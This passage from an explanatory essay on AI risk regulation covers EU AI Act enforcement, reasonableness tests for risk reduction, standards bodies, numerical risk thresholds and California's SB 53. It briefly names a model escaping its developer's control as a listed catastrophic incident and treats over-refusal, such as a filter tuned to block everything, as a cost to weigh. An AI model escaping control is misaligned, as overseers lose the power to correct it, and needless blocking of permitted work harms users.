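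Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models, whether or not the developer signed the Code. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

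These are strong powers, but the Commission has no published numerical limit to show that a developer accepts too much risk. It would have to find flaws in the developer's reasoning, which takes expert staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that the AI Office had too few such staff, and they wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people.

### What affected people can do

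The Act gives affected people several ways to take part, mostly after somebody else has decided what risk is acceptable.

Some deployers, including public bodies and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness, will have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. They must describe who might be affected and how, but don't have to get those people's agreement. The 2026 amendments instruct the AI Office to produce a questionnaire, with an automated tool, to simplify the assessments. This could make the assessments more consistent, but a deployer could complete one without talking to anyone outside the organisation.

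Anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. The AI Office may act on such complaints about the systems it supervises even before it opens a formal investigation. People can also request an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. But a complaint has to be about a breach, so someone harmed by a system whose developer followed every required step and accepted a 2% error rate may have no grounds for one, even if most people would find 2% too high.

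Standards consultations come earlier, when comments could still change the risk measure. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) draws on research for the Ada Lovelace Institute to list barriers that keep civil society groups out of these consultations. The groups lack money for the work, often don't qualify to take part, and have little influence when they do take part. Large technology companies can pay staff to attend the meetings.

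The Code of Practice lists surveys and community consultations as ways developers may learn about a risk. These could improve a developer's estimate of harm to vulnerable people, but nothing requires the developer to ask those people how much risk they would accept. In Britain, by contrast, anyone could comment on the draft safety principles for driverless cars.

### How much risk reduction is enough

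The Commission's first draft of the Act, from 2021, required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this unworkable, because a developer can always add one more safeguard. They cite medical devices, where the Commission objected in 2010 to a standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of reducing a risk. After the standard changed, the organisations that certify devices reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer could stop reducing risks. One consultant's solution was to keep the economic analysis in a separate document.

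For an override, the literal reading leads to an absurd result, because it is always technically feasible to lower the threshold until the override blocks everything. Fraser and Bello y Villarino mention a similar case from guidance on medical devices, in which reducing an electrosurgical tool's power until it no longer works would remove some risks but leave patients worse off overall.

They propose a reasonableness test instead, based on negligence law. It weighs how likely and how severe the harm would be, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the system's usefulness. The last factor would make over-refusal part of the legal test.

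To keep the test cautious, they suggest a British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this rule, a company may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a second check on each action costs €3 million a year and prevents €1 million of expected harm. The check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if "grossly disproportionate" meant more than five times the benefit, the company would have to add the check, because it costs only three times the benefit.

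A fixed multiple changes only the weight of harm relative to cost, so it has the same effect as a lower threshold. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that in some British practice the multiple rises with the risk. If it rises with the size of the possible harm, it gives disasters extra weight, and somebody has to choose that attitude to risk.

The legislators accepted only part of this advice. The European Parliament had proposed that risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable and that developers involve outside experts and stakeholders where relevant. Article 9 now contains neither provision. It does keep the Parliament's wording "as far as technically feasible", and another paragraph limits the article to risks that developers can "reasonably" reduce through design or information. A developer can therefore still argue that a precaution would be unreasonable, but has less guidance on how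 to do so.

### The dispute over standards bodies

If the Act doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, standards and industry practice probably will. Fraser and Bello y Villarino object that this leaves questions of public policy to organisations that have little experience of human rights and are made up mostly of people from the technology industry. A technical committee is well qualified to specify how to test a sensor, but it has no special authority to decide how many people may drink contaminated water so that others keep their supply.

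Industry practice can also change for commercial reasons. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite a January 2023 report that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted in AI products in order to compete with OpenAI. If regulators define the state of the art by what leading companies do, one company's decision to take more risk can lower the standard for all of them.

One argument for leaving the decision to developers and standards bodies is that they know the technology better than officials do. Fraser and Bello y Villarino themselves accept that governments have to share the work, and that even judges struggle to weigh the costs and benefits of complex designs. The argument is convincing for estimating how often a system fails, but much weaker for deciding how much risk outsiders should bear, because an engineer can know the failure rate without knowing what rate would be fair to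 them.

Developers can also act faster than legislators. Anthropic rewrote Fable's biology filter within about two months of releasing the model, while EU legislators have just delayed many of the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. A law that fixed a filter's settings would soon be out of date. But the acceptable chance of a mass-casualty attack need not change with each new model, so a public body could set that limit and leave the filter to the developer.

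### Proposals for public thresholds

Other industries already work this way. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give several examples:

- In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.
- In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.
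- For rocket launches, US regulators used to limit each of three hazards to 30 in a million. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total.

The rocket example matters for AI because a risk limit means little until somebody defines what it covers. If a regulator applied the 30-in-a-million limit to each scenario separately, a developer could divide the same danger into ten scenarios and accept a total risk of 300 in a million.

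Koessler and colleagues explain that a threshold can be a single expected value or a set of limits for harms of different sizes. Regulators who deal with deaths mostly use a set of limits, and their attitude to risk can be inferred from those limits. Suppose a regulator tolerates an accident that kills ten people once in 1,000 years. Tolerating one that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years would be risk-neutral, because each limit allows an average of one death per century. Tolerating the larger accident only once in 100,000 years would be risk-averse, because that limit allows a tenth as many deaths on average.

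A public threshold would meet much of the demand for flexibility, because developers could still choose their own safeguards. It would also let regulators treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, by applying the same limit on expected deaths to both.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well. Developers have few past incidents to learn from and know little about attackers. Governments may have intelligence about attackers but know less about the models. A strict limit also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates, and regulators would need a lot of expertise to check them. Koessler and colleagues therefore want thresholds to inform decisions about AI for now, not determine them. For example, thresholds could help set the capability tiers that developers already have.

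They also acknowledge that people will disagree about how much to value a life or how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. They see this as a reason to start the discussion early, because companies already make these judgements implicitly each time they release a model. The discussion could include public consultations, and US nuclear regulators provide a precedent.

### California puts numbers on severity

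Unlike the EU's definition, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets numerical thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

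These numbers describe only severity. The law doesn't assign a probability to "foreseeable and material", so it doesn't determine whether a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths is worse than a 1% chance of 60. The cutoffs can also exclude small harms to many people. If a faulty agent deleted a million users' files and each user lost $500, the damage would be $500 million, half the minimum.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model reaches one. Californians can therefore read criteria that, in the EU, a developer might show only to regulators. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but the law doesn't let the state reject a threshold for being too lax. This gives developers a reason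 to keep their commitments vague, since promising more caution creates more ways to violate the framework.
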